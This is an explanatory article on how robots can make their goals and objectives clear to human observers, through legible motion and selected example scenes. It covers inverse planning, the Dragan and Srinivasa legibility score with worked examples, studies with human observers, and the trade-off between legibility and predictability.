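# Legible robot motion and selected examples: two ways to show people what a robot is after

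## How people infer what a robot wants by watching it

People who work beside robots, ride in them or teach them have to judge what a robot will do next, mostly from how it moves. Roboticists have developed two ways to make that judgment easier. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. To produce it, the robot departs from the most direct path. Example selection keeps the robot's ordinary best behavior and chooses the situations in which people see it, so that they learn which trade-offs the robot makes. Both methods depend on an account from psychology of how people make sense of action.

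Two objects stand close together on a table, and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) point out in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* that the direct reach, which most people would expect, is hard to read here because much of the same motion would work almost as well for the object on the left. A person clearing the same table has to wait to find out which object to leave alone.

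Suppose a self-driving car must change lanes quickly to make a right turn. It brakes hard and merges behind another car. A passenger who knew that this car puts safety far above speed would have expected the braking. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that a newcomer may be surprised and even frightened. The newcomer cannot yet tell how the car weighs speed against distance from other cars.

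People make this second kind of judgment on real streets. The Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, who was in a crosswalk in front of a driverless Waymo. The car began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end. Schreiber concluded that the company had reprogrammed the cars to be more aggressive, and a Waymo product director confirmed that it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He could infer this from one maneuver because it differed from how the cars were expected to behave. As Bindley told NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the earlier cars would always let the other driver go first when two arrived at a four-way stop together.

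### Goals and objectives

The person at the table does not know the robot's goal, which is the end state it is heading for now. The passenger in the car knows the goal (the right lane, then the turn) but not the objective, or reward function, which is the rule that scores everything the robot might do and so determines its behavior in every situation.

Two more terms are needed to write an objective down. A trajectory is the full path of a movement, or the full sequence of actions, from start to end. A scene is the situation in which the robot acts, with its starting point, the objects, the obstacles and the other agents. Huang and colleagues treat the objective as a weighted sum. The things it counts, such as seconds spent or closeness to other cars, are its features, and each feature has a weight that sets how much it counts. For a trajectory ξ the reward is

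R(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

where each φ is the total of one feature along the trajectory and each θ is its weight. In any scene, the robot takes the trajectory with the highest reward.

As an invented example of how the weights produce the behavior, suppose that merging in front of the other car takes 4 seconds and brings 3 units of closeness, while braking and merging behind takes 9 seconds and brings 1 unit. A car that penalizes a second and a unit of closeness equally scores −7 for merging in front and −10 for merging behind, so it merges in front. If closeness counts four times as much as a second, the scores become −16 and −13, and the car brakes. A passenger who sees it brake can infer only that a unit of closeness counts for more than 2.5 seconds of delay, because any weight above that would produce the same maneuver.

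An objective is harder to infer than a goal. When a robot arm reaches for one of a few objects on a table, its goal is clear once it arrives, but the weights in a car's objective can take infinitely many values, and no single trajectory determines them. Huang and colleagues ask only for a passenger to understand the trade-offs qualitatively, without the equation, and well enough to anticipate what the car will do in traffic the passenger hasn't seen it handle.

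People mix goals and objectives in ordinary speech. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers described the goals of a robot that was still learning its task. One said that "the robot wants to push the box quick", which includes both a goal and a preference about how to reach it. Another doubted that the robot had any idea of a goal.

### The principle of rational action

A movement alone does not reveal its purpose. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely (2007) give the example of a friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup. The friend might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup down or measure the water, and an observer cannot tell which by watching the pouring. Csibra and Gergely call this an inverse problem, because the evidence fits many answers and the observer can choose between them only by making further assumptions. The human visual system solves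 a similar problem when it assumes that light falls from above to tell the bumps on a surface from the hollows.

To infer a goal from an action, observers also assume that the action is efficient. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action, and Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, use it to explain how one-year-olds interpret what others do. An observer takes an end state to be the goal if the action is the most efficient way available to reach it, given the constraints of the situation.

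In the standard test, infants watch a figure move along, jump, and come to rest next to another object. If the figure jumped over a barrier, the jump makes sense as a way of getting to the object, and infants from at least six months old treat reaching the object as the goal. If there was no barrier, they do not. Csibra and Gergely argue in *Teleological understanding of actions* that infants do more than expect the shortest path, because a path is shortest only relative to an end point, so the expectation already presupposes a goal. Infants also take other kinds of effort into account. They judge a sequence with fewer steps more efficient, and do not necessarily prefer a short route if it means squeezing through a narrow opening. When one-year-olds see the jump but a screen hides the ground beneath it, they infer that a barrier is there.

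Infants also interpret the movements of robots, boxes, balls and flat shapes on a screen this way, even without any sign that the thing is alive. This matters for robotics because the other two ways of inferring a goal work less well with machines. One is to recall what an action usually leads to, which doesn't help when the action is unfamiliar. The other is to imagine what goal you would have if you moved that way, which is harder when the body is unlike your own. People can still assume that a robot moves efficiently toward its goal, but Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that an observer who knows too little about the constraints on the actor can infer the wrong goal, and few people know which movements are efficient for a jointed metal arm.

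### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation. Planning starts from a goal and works out actions. Inverse planning starts from the actions and asks, of each candidate goal, how likely a roughly rational agent with that goal would have been to act this way. Bayes' rule then combines the answer with what the observer believed beforehand:

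P(goal | actions, scene) ∝ P(actions | goal, scene) × P(goal | scene)

After watching the robot, the observer's belief in a goal is proportional to how well that goal predicts the robot's actions, multiplied by how plausible the goal was at the start. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each result by the total over all candidate goals turns the results into probabilities.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each of the 99 clips paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Every maze had a wall, which was solid in some clips and had a gap in others. When the dot went around a solid wall, people rated A and B about equally likely. When the dot took the same path but a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B, they rated B less likely. The viewers must therefore have taken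 into account a route that the dot could have used but did not.

The best version of the model, in which the dot occasionally changed its goal, correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97. But a crude rule based only on what the dot's latest step moved toward reached 0.96, so the high correlation does little to favor the model. Better evidence comes from a small set of clips in which the latest step was ambiguous and the earlier path was not. People drew on the earlier path in these clips, as inverse planning predicts and the crude rule does not. The gap in correlation widened when another 16 people judged earlier moments in hindsight (0.95 against 0.91). It was largest when 23 people watched complete journeys and then predicted the route from a new starting point. There, a model that allowed for a stop along the way reached 0.96, and an extended form of the crude rule reached 0.54.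 This last task is the closest to that of the passenger, who also has to apply what one trip revealed to the next.

The experiments tested the theory under favorable conditions. The experimenters told participants that they were watching intelligent aliens, so participants didn't have to decide whether the dot had goals. The model's penalties for different moves were also set in advance, and Baker and colleagues list this as one of the assumptions that still needed a direct test.

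Inverse planning needs one more ingredient, because real agents are not perfectly efficient and observers do not expect them to be. If they did, a single wasted step would rule out every goal. The usual remedy is to treat the agent as noisily rational: it chooses better options more often, and the probability of a trajectory falls exponentially as its cost rises. Dragan and Srinivasa write this as

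P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C(ξ))

where C is the cost the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path. A trajectory that costs one unit more than another is then about 37 percent as likely, and one that costs five units more is less than 1 percent as likely. Many versions multiply the cost by a number β that sets how strict the observer is. A high β describes an agent that hardly ever strays from the best option, and at zero every option is equally likely. When the model scores trajectories by reward, the reward takes the place of the negative cost. The assumption remains in everyday use: Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from it and then let β differ from feature to feature, since a person may attend closely to one thing and neglect another.

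Inferring a whole reward function is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Usually a robot observes a person and infers the person's reward function, but here the person observes the robot and infers the robot's.

The theory is better supported for goals than for objectives. In the maze studies, it closely matched people's judgments about where a dot was going. For objectives, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2019) compared several models of how people learn from a robot's behavior, and the results suggested that none fully captured how people extrapolate from the examples they see.

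### Two levers

An observer who reasons this way draws on the robot's trajectory and the scene. A robot with an observer model, a mathematical model of how a person watching it updates their beliefs about it, can use either one to influence those beliefs.

The first way to make a robot's goal clearer is to change its trajectory while leaving the scene as it is. Suppose the arm starts by swinging right, which adds 0.2 units to the minimum cost of reaching the right-hand object and 1.2 units to the minimum cost of reaching the left-hand one. An observer who began undecided now gives the right-hand object a probability of about 73 percent. If the swing had added the same cost to both, that probability would have stayed at 50 percent. Dragan and Srinivasa have the robot search for such trajectories by maximizing a legibility score, which rewards a high probability for the true goal early in the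 movement.

The second way to show people a robot's objective is to choose the scenes in which they watch it, while the robot always takes the best trajectory for that objective. Most scenes reveal little. On an empty highway, a car keeps to its lane at the speed limit whatever its weights, because with nobody nearby the closeness term is zero for every option. If another car is in the lane it has to enter, a cautious car and an aggressive one behave differently. Huang and colleagues search for the sequence of scenes that most increases the probability the observer assigns to the true objective.

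Legible motion and selected examples suit different situations. A person reaching across the same table as the robot needs to know its goal within a second or so, in a scene neither of them chose. The robot can change only its motion, which makes its path less efficient. Selecting example scenes doesn't reduce the robot's efficiency, but someone has to be free to choose them and the person needs time to watch. Huang and colleagues intend this method for a training phase before people start to rely on the robot.

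### Robots that learn from people

Being able to infer a robot's objective matters more when engineers haven't written and checked that objective by hand. Many robots now learn their objectives from the people who use them, and what they learn can be wrong. Merker and colleagues describe someone teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on holding the cup upright and not hitting anything, so the cup sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes stays farther away. The teacher cares about the laptop but finds it difficult to attend to everything at once. From the demonstrations alone, the robot cannot tell whether the teacher didn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. It gives the laptop too little weight and later carries the coffee uncomfortably close to it.

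The teacher may not notice for some time that the robot has learned the wrong weight. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned, and observes that watching the robot at work reveals only parts of the learning. People can correct only what they can see. When the laptop is well away from the route, a robot with the wrong weight carries the coffee cup just as a correctly taught one would. If the laptop is next to the direct path, the same robot carries the cup past it at a distance the teacher can see and object to.

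## How a robot computes legible motion

To make its goal clear through its motion, a robot needs a measure of how clearly a path shows that goal and a way to find clearer paths. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) provided the measure. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) added a search that produces the paths, and a 2014 article by Dragan and Srinivasa combined the two. The robot calculates what goal an observer would infer from each part of a path, then changes the path so that the observer would infer the right goal sooner.

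### From expected cost to goal probability

The calculation starts with the cost C that the observer has in mind, which can differ from the cost the robot actually pays. The easiest reach for a jointed arm may be a curve, while a person watching expects the hand to go straight to the object. In most of their examples Dragan and Srinivasa use the squared speed added up along the path:

C(ξ) = ½ ∫ |ξ′(t)|² dt

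where ξ′(t) is the velocity at time t. The cheapest path is then a straight line at constant speed. Plain path length also makes the straight line cheapest, and it is easier to work with by hand.

Suppose the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. As in inverse planning, the observer needs the probability of this movement under each candidate goal G. That probability is a ratio. On top are all the paths from S to G that begin with the movement seen so far, and underneath are all the paths from S to G. Each path counts in proportion to exp(−C), as it does for any noisily rational agent. Nobody can add up infinitely many paths in real time, so Dragan and Srinivasa replace each sum with its largest term, which belongs to the cheapest path. If V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, the result is

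P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

P(G) is the observer's initial belief in the goal, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The cost of the path so far, C(S→Q), is the same for every goal, so it cancels out and leaves V_G(S) − V_G(Q), which is how much the robot has reduced its remaining cost to each goal. The observer favors the goal toward which the robot has made the most progress, so two different paths through the same point give the observer the same belief there.

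### Two objects on a table

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one object at (1, 4) and another at (−1, 4), and cost is path length. The hand is reaching for the object on the right, and the observer is initially undecided between the two.

Halfway along the straight path, the hand is at (0.5, 2), which is 2.06 units from the right-hand object and 2.50 from the left-hand one. Both objects were 4.12 units away at the start, so only the remaining distances affect the odds. The odds in favor of the right-hand object are exp(2.50 − 2.06), or about 1.55 to 1, which is a probability of 0.61.

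If the hand instead passes through (1.5, 2), it is still 2.06 units from the right-hand object but 3.20 from the left-hand one. The odds rise to about 3.13 to 1 and the probability to 0.76. The bent path, made of two straight pieces, is 4.56 units long, 10.6 percent longer than the direct path.

| Distance covered toward the objects | Straight path | Path through (1.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.54 | 0.61 |
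| Half | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The observer is as sure a quarter of the way along the bent path as they would be halfway along the straight one. The values in the last row stay below 1 because the formula allows for a hand that passes over one object on its way to the other, two units farther on. An observer who expects fewer detours would be surer at every stage.

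### The legibility score and the search for a better path

A person clearing the same table benefits most from knowing the goal early. The legibility score therefore averages the probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement and gives the early moments more weight:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero at the end. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1. If both hands in the example approach the objects at the same steady rate, the straight path scores 0.58 and the bent path 0.65.

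Researchers still use this score. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a robot moving through a hallway minimizes a weighted sum of two terms. One covers safety, efficiency and obstacles, and the other is high when the robot's early movements don't show where it is going. The goal can also be a side to pass on. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work in which a robot signals whether it will pass an oncoming person on the left or right.

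To find a path with a high score, Dragan and Srinivasa use gradient ascent, which improves a solution through many small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. The robot represents its path as a list of waypoints and begins with the efficient path. It calculates which small shift of each waypoint would help most, moves the waypoints and repeats the calculation:

ξ_next = ξ + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇Legibility(ξ)

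Here ∇Legibility is the set of most helpful shifts, and η controls the step size. M spreads each shift over the neighboring waypoints to keep the path smooth. The start and goal stay fixed.

In a scene with two goals and the squared-speed cost, the most helpful shift has the same direction at every waypoint, away from the wrong object and toward the intended one. The path to the right-hand object therefore bulges out to the right. An animator would recognize this as exaggeration, one of the twelve principles of Disney animation. Here it results from maximizing the score, not from any rule about exaggeration that Dragan and Srinivasa put into the program.

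The worked example shows why the search leaves the straight path. Moving the halfway point from (0.5, 2) to (0.6, 2) raises the probability there from 0.61 to 0.63 and lengthens the path by only about 0.1 percent. Even a slight bend makes the goal clearer, and it adds almost no length because the straight path is the shortest one. Larger bends have a higher cost, but the legibility score does not include cost. With squared speed as the cost, the score keeps rising however far the path bulges, so Dragan and Srinivasa have to cap C to keep the motion from becoming too strange to read.

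Gradient ascent can also stop at a path that is better than its close neighbors without being the best overall, so the result may depend on where the search began. The choice of f determines whether the bulge comes early or late. If the observer expects the robot to keep well clear of an obstacle, the search may push the path closer to it than expected, because that detour would make no sense for the other goal.

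### Closer goals and a goal in the middle

The closer together two objects are, the less clearly a direct reach shows which one the robot is reaching for. If the objects in the example stand at (0.5, 4) and (−0.5, 4), the halfway probability on the straight path drops from 0.61 to 0.53. The same bend as before, which moves the halfway point one unit to the right, raises it only to 0.63. No bend can raise it above 0.73, because the distances to two objects one unit apart cannot differ by more than one unit. With their own cost function, Dragan and Srinivasa found that closer goals led to a more exaggerated path after the same number of steps.

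Bringing both objects closer to the robot has a similar effect. With every distance halved, the straight path gives 0.55 at the halfway point. The robot could still turn to the other object without travelling much farther, so the observer has less reason to rule that object out.

Exaggeration stops helping when the goal has a neighbor on each side. Suppose the hand is reaching for a third object, placed between the other two at (0, 4). Halfway along the straight path, this middle object has a probability of 0.36. If the hand bends to the right and passes through (0.5, 2), the middle object falls to 0.35 and the right-hand object becomes the best guess at 0.40. Bending left does the same for the left-hand object. The straight path is therefore already the most legible one, even though it only slightly favors the middle object.

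### The first test with people

A path that scores higher in the model is useful only if people recognize the robot's goal sooner when they watch it. Dragan and colleagues reported experimental evidence in 2013 that they do, and Dragan and Srinivasa give the details. They recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some judged whether movements matched their expectations, and the others, about 250 after exclusions, took the legibility test.

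Each person in the legibility test watched one video of a reach for one of two objects close together. The reach was either direct or exaggerated, and the character was a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human. The experimenters slowed the videos down, and they cropped out the human's head so that gaze would not reveal the target. For HERB, they kept timing, elbow position and finger movement the same in both versions. Viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Right answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero.

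The exaggerated reaches had a mean score of 6.75 and the direct ones 5.73. Guessing at random moments would have produced about 2.5. The difference between the reaches was statistically significant (p = 0.019) but small, with the type of reach accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in scores. The model's own ratings of HERB's two reaches were also close, at 0.67 for the exaggerated reach and 0.63 for the direct one. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the small effects mainly to the difficulty of finding the cost function each observer has in mind.

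The advantage was clear for the dot and HERB and weaker for the human. People who watched the human exaggerate usually named the right object but took longer to commit to an answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations about human movement that even slightly odd motion makes them less confident.

### When straight motion is clearer

Two later experiments found that exaggeration did not help, or even made the motion less legible. Zhao, Shome and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths* (2014), seated 30 people in front of a real two-armed Baxter robot and a row of 15 cups. The robot reached for ten of the cups in five ways. Each person watched 150 eight-second reaches and kept a pointer aimed at the cup they thought the robot was going for. They settled on the right cup soonest when the hand moved in a straight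 line and pointed at the cup. They were next fastest when the hand pointed at the cup but followed an exaggerated curve.

This is weaker evidence against exaggeration than the ranking suggests, because none of the study's pairwise tests found a statistically significant difference between the straight and curved pointing reaches. The direction of the hand mattered more. When the hand took the same straight line but pointed down at the table, people needed significantly longer to find the exact cup in all three rounds of trials. The efficient reach, which moved the joints least, was the hardest to read early on, although people improved at it with practice. A straight line for the hand is not the shortest movement for the arm, so the results are consistent with Dragan and colleagues' view that efficient motion can be unclear.

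Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, first studied how people reach for objects. They asked 14 participants to reach for one of two bottles, once in front of someone working on a laptop and once in front of an observer to whom they had to show their choice through movement alone. With the observer watching, the average reach took 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and the hand opened to its widest earlier in the movement. Many participants also changed their grasp, for example by taking the farther bottle from the top, but noticeable exaggeration was rare.

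The researchers then gave a simulated arm every combination of these cues and showed the videos to another 30 people. The score was the fraction of the video that someone watched before naming the right object, with a wrong answer counting as 1, so lower was better. The average was 0.533 without any cue and 0.629 with exaggeration alone. It fell to 0.444, the lowest of any combination, when the arm combined exaggeration with a changed grasp, a slower reach and an earlier opening of the hand. People evidently had trouble with exaggeration alone, but it did no harm when the hand also showed which object it was about to take.

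The number of objects could explain part of the disagreement with the first test. Zhao and colleagues point out that the earlier work used two targets, while theirs used a crowded row. The model also predicts this effect, because among many cups a curve away from one neighbor leads toward the other. *Through the Clutter* supports this explanation. It describes a planner that accounts for how cluttered the scene is. In an in-person study with Baxter robots sorting tools, the planner's motions were significantly more legible than those of an existing method.

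Zhao and colleagues designed their curves after the general idea, and Kebüde and colleagues took theirs from the movements of one participant in the bottle experiment. Neither study computed its curves by maximizing the legibility score for the scene. The two studies show that exaggeration doesn't work as a fixed gesture that a designer can add to any reach, but they do not directly test a robot that computes where to bend, or whether to bend at all.

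In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several of these methods in a series of experiments and found that some of the variation in how well each method did came from the design of the arm and the measure of success. Kebüde and colleagues suspect that their own results were also affected by showing participants the motion on a flat screen from a single viewpoint, where depth was hard to judge.

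### Observers with a limited view

The original model assumes an observer who knows exactly where the robot is at every moment. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) dropped that assumption. Someone sitting beside a robot may hardly notice when its hand swings toward or away from them, though the swing is obvious from the front.

One method projects the path and the objects onto the flat image that the observer sees and measures the cost there, leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher in the image, so the search produces a path that exaggerates upward instead of to the right. That path is less legible to someone who can see everything, and its cost to the robot is no higher.

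The method also handles objects that block the observer's view. While the robot is hidden, the observer can only estimate its position from where it disappeared and how long ago. Changing the hidden part of the path doesn't affect what the observer believes, so the robot moves nearly straight through it and exaggerates its motion where the observer can see it. Once the robot reappears, its hidden route no longer matters because the formula depends only on its current position.

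Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both parts online, comparing paths of equal cost and duration. In the first test, 94 people watched a dot cross a hidden area with a small window. The new method sent the dot past the window, while the old one exaggerated the motion to the right and missed it. The new path was significantly more legible, and most of its advantage came while the dot was at the window. In the second test, 196 people watched from the side, and the path designed for that view scored higher (p = 0.040). Both paths became less legible at the end, when the dot came down toward its goal, and several people wrote that it seemed to be changing goals.

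In the third test, people watched a simulated robot arm from one of two angles. They named the right goal 44 percent of the time when the path suited their viewpoint and 20 percent of the time when it didn't. The improvement is large, but both rates are below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two bottles on the table. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the arm alone may not be able to convey the goal from some angles, and that the robot may also have to use its head and torso.

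Mobile robots can also choose where to be seen. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni designed paths that keep a robot waiter in a particular customer's view and put the movements that reveal its goal where that customer can see them. They tested the paths with 300 people, who watched videos of restaurant scenes from a customer's position. A robot in view can still go unnoticed, and *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* reports that distraction changes how well legible motion works in a hallway.

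*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) describes a simulated robot that plans entire routes for an observer who sees only some of the squares in a maze. At each step the robot receives a penalty that grows with the distance between the observer's belief and the truth. One maze had three possible goals and a single visible row. A robot bound for the left-hand goal went to the leftmost visible square, disappeared, and returned to the same square several times before continuing. Each appearance gave the observer more evidence for the left-hand goal. So did each disappearance, because a robot heading for another goal would probably have appeared in the next visible square.

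In a second maze, when the observer had only a 50 percent chance of noticing the robot in a visible square, the robot took a longer route with more visible squares and did not wait in one place. The observers in these mazes were equations in which every appearance counted as evidence about the goal, but a person who saw a robot return to the same doorway three times might decide that it was stuck.

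### Learned motion with adjustable clarity

More recent systems train a model to produce legible paths so that the robot doesn't have to search for each one. Many use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise step by step into something that resembles their training examples. An earlier system of this kind, Legibility Diffuser, learns from demonstrations and imitates the most legible ones. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) object in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* that such methods offer only one level of legibility. A shorter path may be better when time is limited, and a robot in a contest may need to hide its goal.

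Shi and colleagues replaced the cost-based probability with a simpler one that depends on how close the hand is to each object. They generated a large set of curves to each goal, chosen so that their widest points covered the whole workspace, and ranked them by a score that gives early positions more weight. They labeled the most ambiguous curve −1, the most legible curve 1, and the middle of the ranking 0, which stands for the path an observer would expect.

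One diffusion model then learned to generate a path for a requested label, and a second learned to turn the path into movements of the arm. At maximum legibility, the system performed about as well as Legibility Diffuser. On a measure that rewards staying away from the wrong object early on, the two scored 3.88 and 3.85 for one target in a three-dimensional reaching task, against 3.05 for a diffusion model that did not account for legibility. The arm always reached its target. The paths became steadily more legible, by the system's own score, as the experimenters raised the label from −1 to 1.

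No people took part, and all the tests were simulated reaches for one of two blocks. Both measures give a better score when the hand keeps away from the wrong block. The exaggerated reaches that confused viewers in the study by Kebüde and colleagues also kept away from the wrong object, so a good score does not guarantee that people would find the motion clear.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticizes Legibility Diffuser for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and for relying on people to tune the strength of the effect by hand. As the example of the middle object shows, the best amount of exaggeration depends on what else is on the table.

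### Legible plans

A robot can also reveal its goal through the order of its actions, such as which room it searches first. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2021) show how to produce such plans with existing software. Their method works with PDDL, a standard language that describes each action by what must be true before it and what it changes.

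An ordinary planner first produces up to 200 different plans that reach the true goal. The program translates each plan into the observer's picture of the task. After every step, for each candidate goal, it compares the cost of the best plan with the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. If the two are nearly equal, the actions make sense for that goal and its probability is high. The program averages the results over the steps of the plan, subtracts a penalty for length and picks the plan with the highest total.

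The translation matters when the observer knows less than the robot. Persiani and Hellström describe a scout robot that searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows it on a map. The robot has found obstacles that the commander's map does not show. A route around them might look to the commander like a trip to a different room. The robot therefore takes a less efficient route over some of the obstacles, because that route clearly leads to the right room on the commander's map.

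Persiani and Hellström tried the method on ten problems from each of nine standard planning tasks. Without a penalty for length, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the shortest ones by the model's measure, and 2.09 times as long. The results varied widely between tasks. In a block-stacking task, the plans were 2.44 times as legible but more than six times as long, because the robot could keep repeating a loop of actions that pointed to its goal. In an intruder-detection task, when the observer saw every action in full, no plan was more legible than the shortest one.

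A small penalty for length reduced the average plan length to 1.36 times that of the shortest plan and kept a legibility gain of 16 percent. A penalty ten times larger removed almost all of the extra length and almost all of the legibility gain. Persiani and Hellström did not test whether people find the plans clearer and left that to future work.

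## What legibility costs in efficiency and predictability

Bending a reach or lengthening a plan makes the robot's goal clear sooner because the robot gives up the most efficient way of getting there. It therefore travels farther, takes longer or uses more energy. It may also move in a way the person watching doesn't expect.

### Inferring the goal and expecting the path

Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish legible motion, which helps an observer infer the goal from the action, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. In their example, someone who sees a person pour coffee beans into a grinder can infer that the person wants coffee, and someone who already knew that would have expected the pouring. They also compare the difference to handwriting, since people take trouble to write legibly for others but use their usual hand in a diary, as a friend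 who opened it would expect.

If G* is the true goal, the two kinds of motion maximize different probabilities:

Predictable motion: the ξ with the highest P(ξ | G*)

Legible motion: the ξ with the highest P(G* | ξ)

By Bayes' rule, the second probability depends on how well the path fits the true goal compared with the other goals, whereas a predictable path only has to fit the true goal. Because the observer expects the robot to keep the cost C low, Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as exp(−C), which is highest for the path with the lowest cost.

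Predictability and legibility coincide when the efficient path to the goal would make no sense for any other goal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* gives the example of a corridor, where a robot driving straight toward one end cannot be heading for the other. The path people expect is therefore also the one that best shows the robot's destination.

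Legibility and predictability conflict when the start of the efficient path would suit another goal almost as well, as in the earlier scene with two objects on a table. Bending the path to the right makes the movement less expected, because by the halfway point it fits the right-hand object about a third less well. But it fits the left-hand object about two thirds less well, so the observer becomes surer that the robot is after the right-hand one.

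### How much clarity a longer path buys

In that scene, a hand at (0, 0) reaches for the right-hand object at (1, 4), while the other object sits at (−1, 4). Cost is path length. The table shows the effect of moving the path's halfway point farther out. The last column compares each path with the straight one, as judged by an observer who knows the goal.

| Halfway point | Extra path length | Probability of the right-hand object at that point | Likelihood of the path, given the goal |
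|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), straight | none | 0.61 | 1 |
| (1.5, 2) | 11% | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| (3, 2) | 56% | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| (6, 2) | 184% | 0.87 | 0.0005 |

The first bend adds only 0.44 units to the path and raises the probability by 0.15. Going on to (3, 2) adds another 1.87 units and raises the probability by only 0.08 more.

No detour can raise the probability the observer assigns to the correct object above 0.88, because the objects are two units apart, which limits the odds to exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. The straight path also reaches 0.88 when the hand arrives at the object. There is no such limit when the cost function is squared speed.

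### When people do not expect the efficient path

Efficiency and predictability decrease together in the table because the example measures both by path length, but they are separate properties. Efficient motion minimizes the robot's own cost function, while predictable motion minimizes the one the observer expects the robot to use. The two match only if the observer expects the cost function that the robot actually uses.

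The robot HERB was a counterexample in Dragan and Srinivasa's first test. Some participants compared motions with their expectations instead of guessing goals. They saw the dot, HERB or the human in its starting position, knew which object it would reach for, and drew the path they expected. They then watched the direct and exaggerated reaches and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched what they had imagined.

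Across all three characters, the direct reach scored 0.8 points higher. The result was clear for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa count the human as also agreeing with the theory, but the p-value they print, 0.28, would not be significant. The theory failed for HERB, where people found the exaggerated reach at least as expected as the direct one. People's drawings matched their ratings. Most drew a straight line for the dot and the human, but for HERB some drew straight lines and others drew curves much like the exaggerated reach.

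To find out why, the researchers asked five people without technical backgrounds to describe how HERB would move and explain their answers. All five gave different accounts. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the right, but because they thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. The other two thought it would grasp the bottle from above or push against the other object for support.

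The answers changed when people had first seen an example of the robot's motion. *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, a doctoral thesis (Dragan, 2015), describes an online follow-up in which 16 people first watched HERB reach directly for an object in another position. About 70 percent then said the direct reach better matched what they expected, while the other 30 percent still chose the exaggerated one.

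HERB's exaggeration made its path longer, but newcomers found the path no less expected. People began to see the exaggeration as a departure once they had seen how the robot normally moves. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that the robot could learn each observer's expectations from demonstrations, or that people could become familiar with how it moves. Their early results suggest that familiarity helps, but much less when the robot's motion starts out unnatural.

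### Limiting the exaggeration

The legibility model handles extreme detours poorly. It divides all of the observer's belief among the objects on the table, so the probabilities add up to 1 however strange the movement is. If the hand swings out to (6, 2), the model still assigns the right-hand object a probability of 0.87, because the swing would be an even stranger way to reach the left-hand one. A person might instead conclude that the robot is broken or is reaching for neither object, which Dragan calls the "something else" hypothesis.

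In an invented example, adding "neither" as a possible goal makes a moderate bend better than a large one. Suppose the observer initially gives equal weight to the right-hand object, the left-hand object and "neither", and that "neither" fits any movement one twentieth as well as an object fits the most direct path to it. On the straight path, the right-hand object then has a probability of 0.59 at the halfway point. This rises to 0.72 if the hand passes through (1.5, 2) instead, falls back to 0.59 at (3, 2), and drops to 0.01 at (6, 2), where the observer is almost certain that the robot is reaching for neither object.

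Dragan and Srinivasa do not add this hypothesis to the model. They put a cap on the cost instead:

Maximize Legibility(ξ), subject to C(ξ) ≤ C_max

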